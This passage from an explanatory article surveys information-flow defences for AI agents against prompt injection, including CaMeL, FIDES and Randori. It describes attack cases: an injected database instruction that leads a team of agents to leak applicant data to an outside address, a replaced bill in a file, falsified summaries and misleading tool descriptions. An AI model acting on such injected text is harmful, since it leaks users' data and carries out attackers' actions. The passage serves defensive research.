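The random codes help because an attacker can't guess what a genuine "sender" field will look like. Without policies, CaMeL still let 25% of the attacks through, because the second model extracted false values and the program used them. The normal policies lowered this only to 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced the small drop to a bug that removed the tags when the second model extracted a value, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. Information-flow control can stop these attacks, but a small software bug can undo most of the benefit.

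Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different weakness in teams of agents. They gave CaMeL to a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie, but the database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

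The fix is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without either protection. However, the attacks did not adapt to the defences, and the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. Adaptive attackers are the main reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model.

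### What these designs leave open

None of these designs can check whether a summary is true. When the second model summarises the mail, the attacker's message can make it add a false deadline or leave out a warning from the bank. The interpreter will correctly record that the summary came from untrusted mail, but the employee may still believe it.

An attacker can also misuse an action that the user wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested its own agent, Randori, which lets a plan explicitly accept an untrusted value when the user's request calls for it. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from the same case, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker had replaced the bill. CaMeL's designers consider this case outside their system's scope. Blocking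 this attack would mean refusing to pay any bill from an untrusted file, so the agent would need another way to check the bill, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund requests.

These designs trust the user, so they don't stop jailbreaks. A user who persuades the planner to write something dangerous doesn't need a tool, so the interpreter has no tool call to block. For the same reason, if a user pastes in text from a website without noticing an injection, the planner reads the injection as part of the request. Context minimisation reduces this risk by deleting the request after the first step, but an injection can still affect that step.

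These defences also don't protect memorised training data. Labels record where a value entered the system during a session, but memorised text was stored in the model's weights before the session began. If a model recites a phone number from its training data, the software has no label showing that the number was private. Preventing such leaks requires changing the training data or filtering the output.

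The designs also rely on some of their own parts being trustworthy. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are safe, but an attacker who publishes a tool can write its description. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a description can do harm without containing a command, by exaggerating how good the tool is so that agents choose it over a better one. The paper proposes generating descriptions from the tool's code, so that the publisher's claims never reach the model.

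### Whether the agents remain useful

One objection to these defences is that they work by removing what makes agents useful. People want an agent that can read an unexpected message, work out what it requires and do it. The benchmark results partly support this objection, as CaMeL's strictest setting cut the number of tasks GPT-5.2 completed by more than half.

Some of the lost tasks are ones a careful company wouldn't want an agent to do alone. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes another system, TypeGuard, that completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack setting without policies and 8 with them. Its designers found that many of the tasks involved moving data in ways "no secure policy would admit", and suggested asking the user about those. AgentDojo has no user to ask, so a blocked task counts as a failure. In an office, someone might approve the same task with one click, although frequent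 requests would bring back the problem of people approving everything.

How much usefulness an agent loses under the stricter patterns also depends heavily on its job. An agent that sorts invoices or answers questions from a fixed catalogue loses little, and its owner gains protection that a cleverly worded email can't remove. A general assistant that handles refunds and follows instructions in documents loses much more. A company could run that assistant with looser controls and accept some risk, or split its work so that a person must approve only the steps that combine untrusted text with a powerful tool. Splitting the work is harder to build but protects more, and the smaller losses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that it may reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning ahead.
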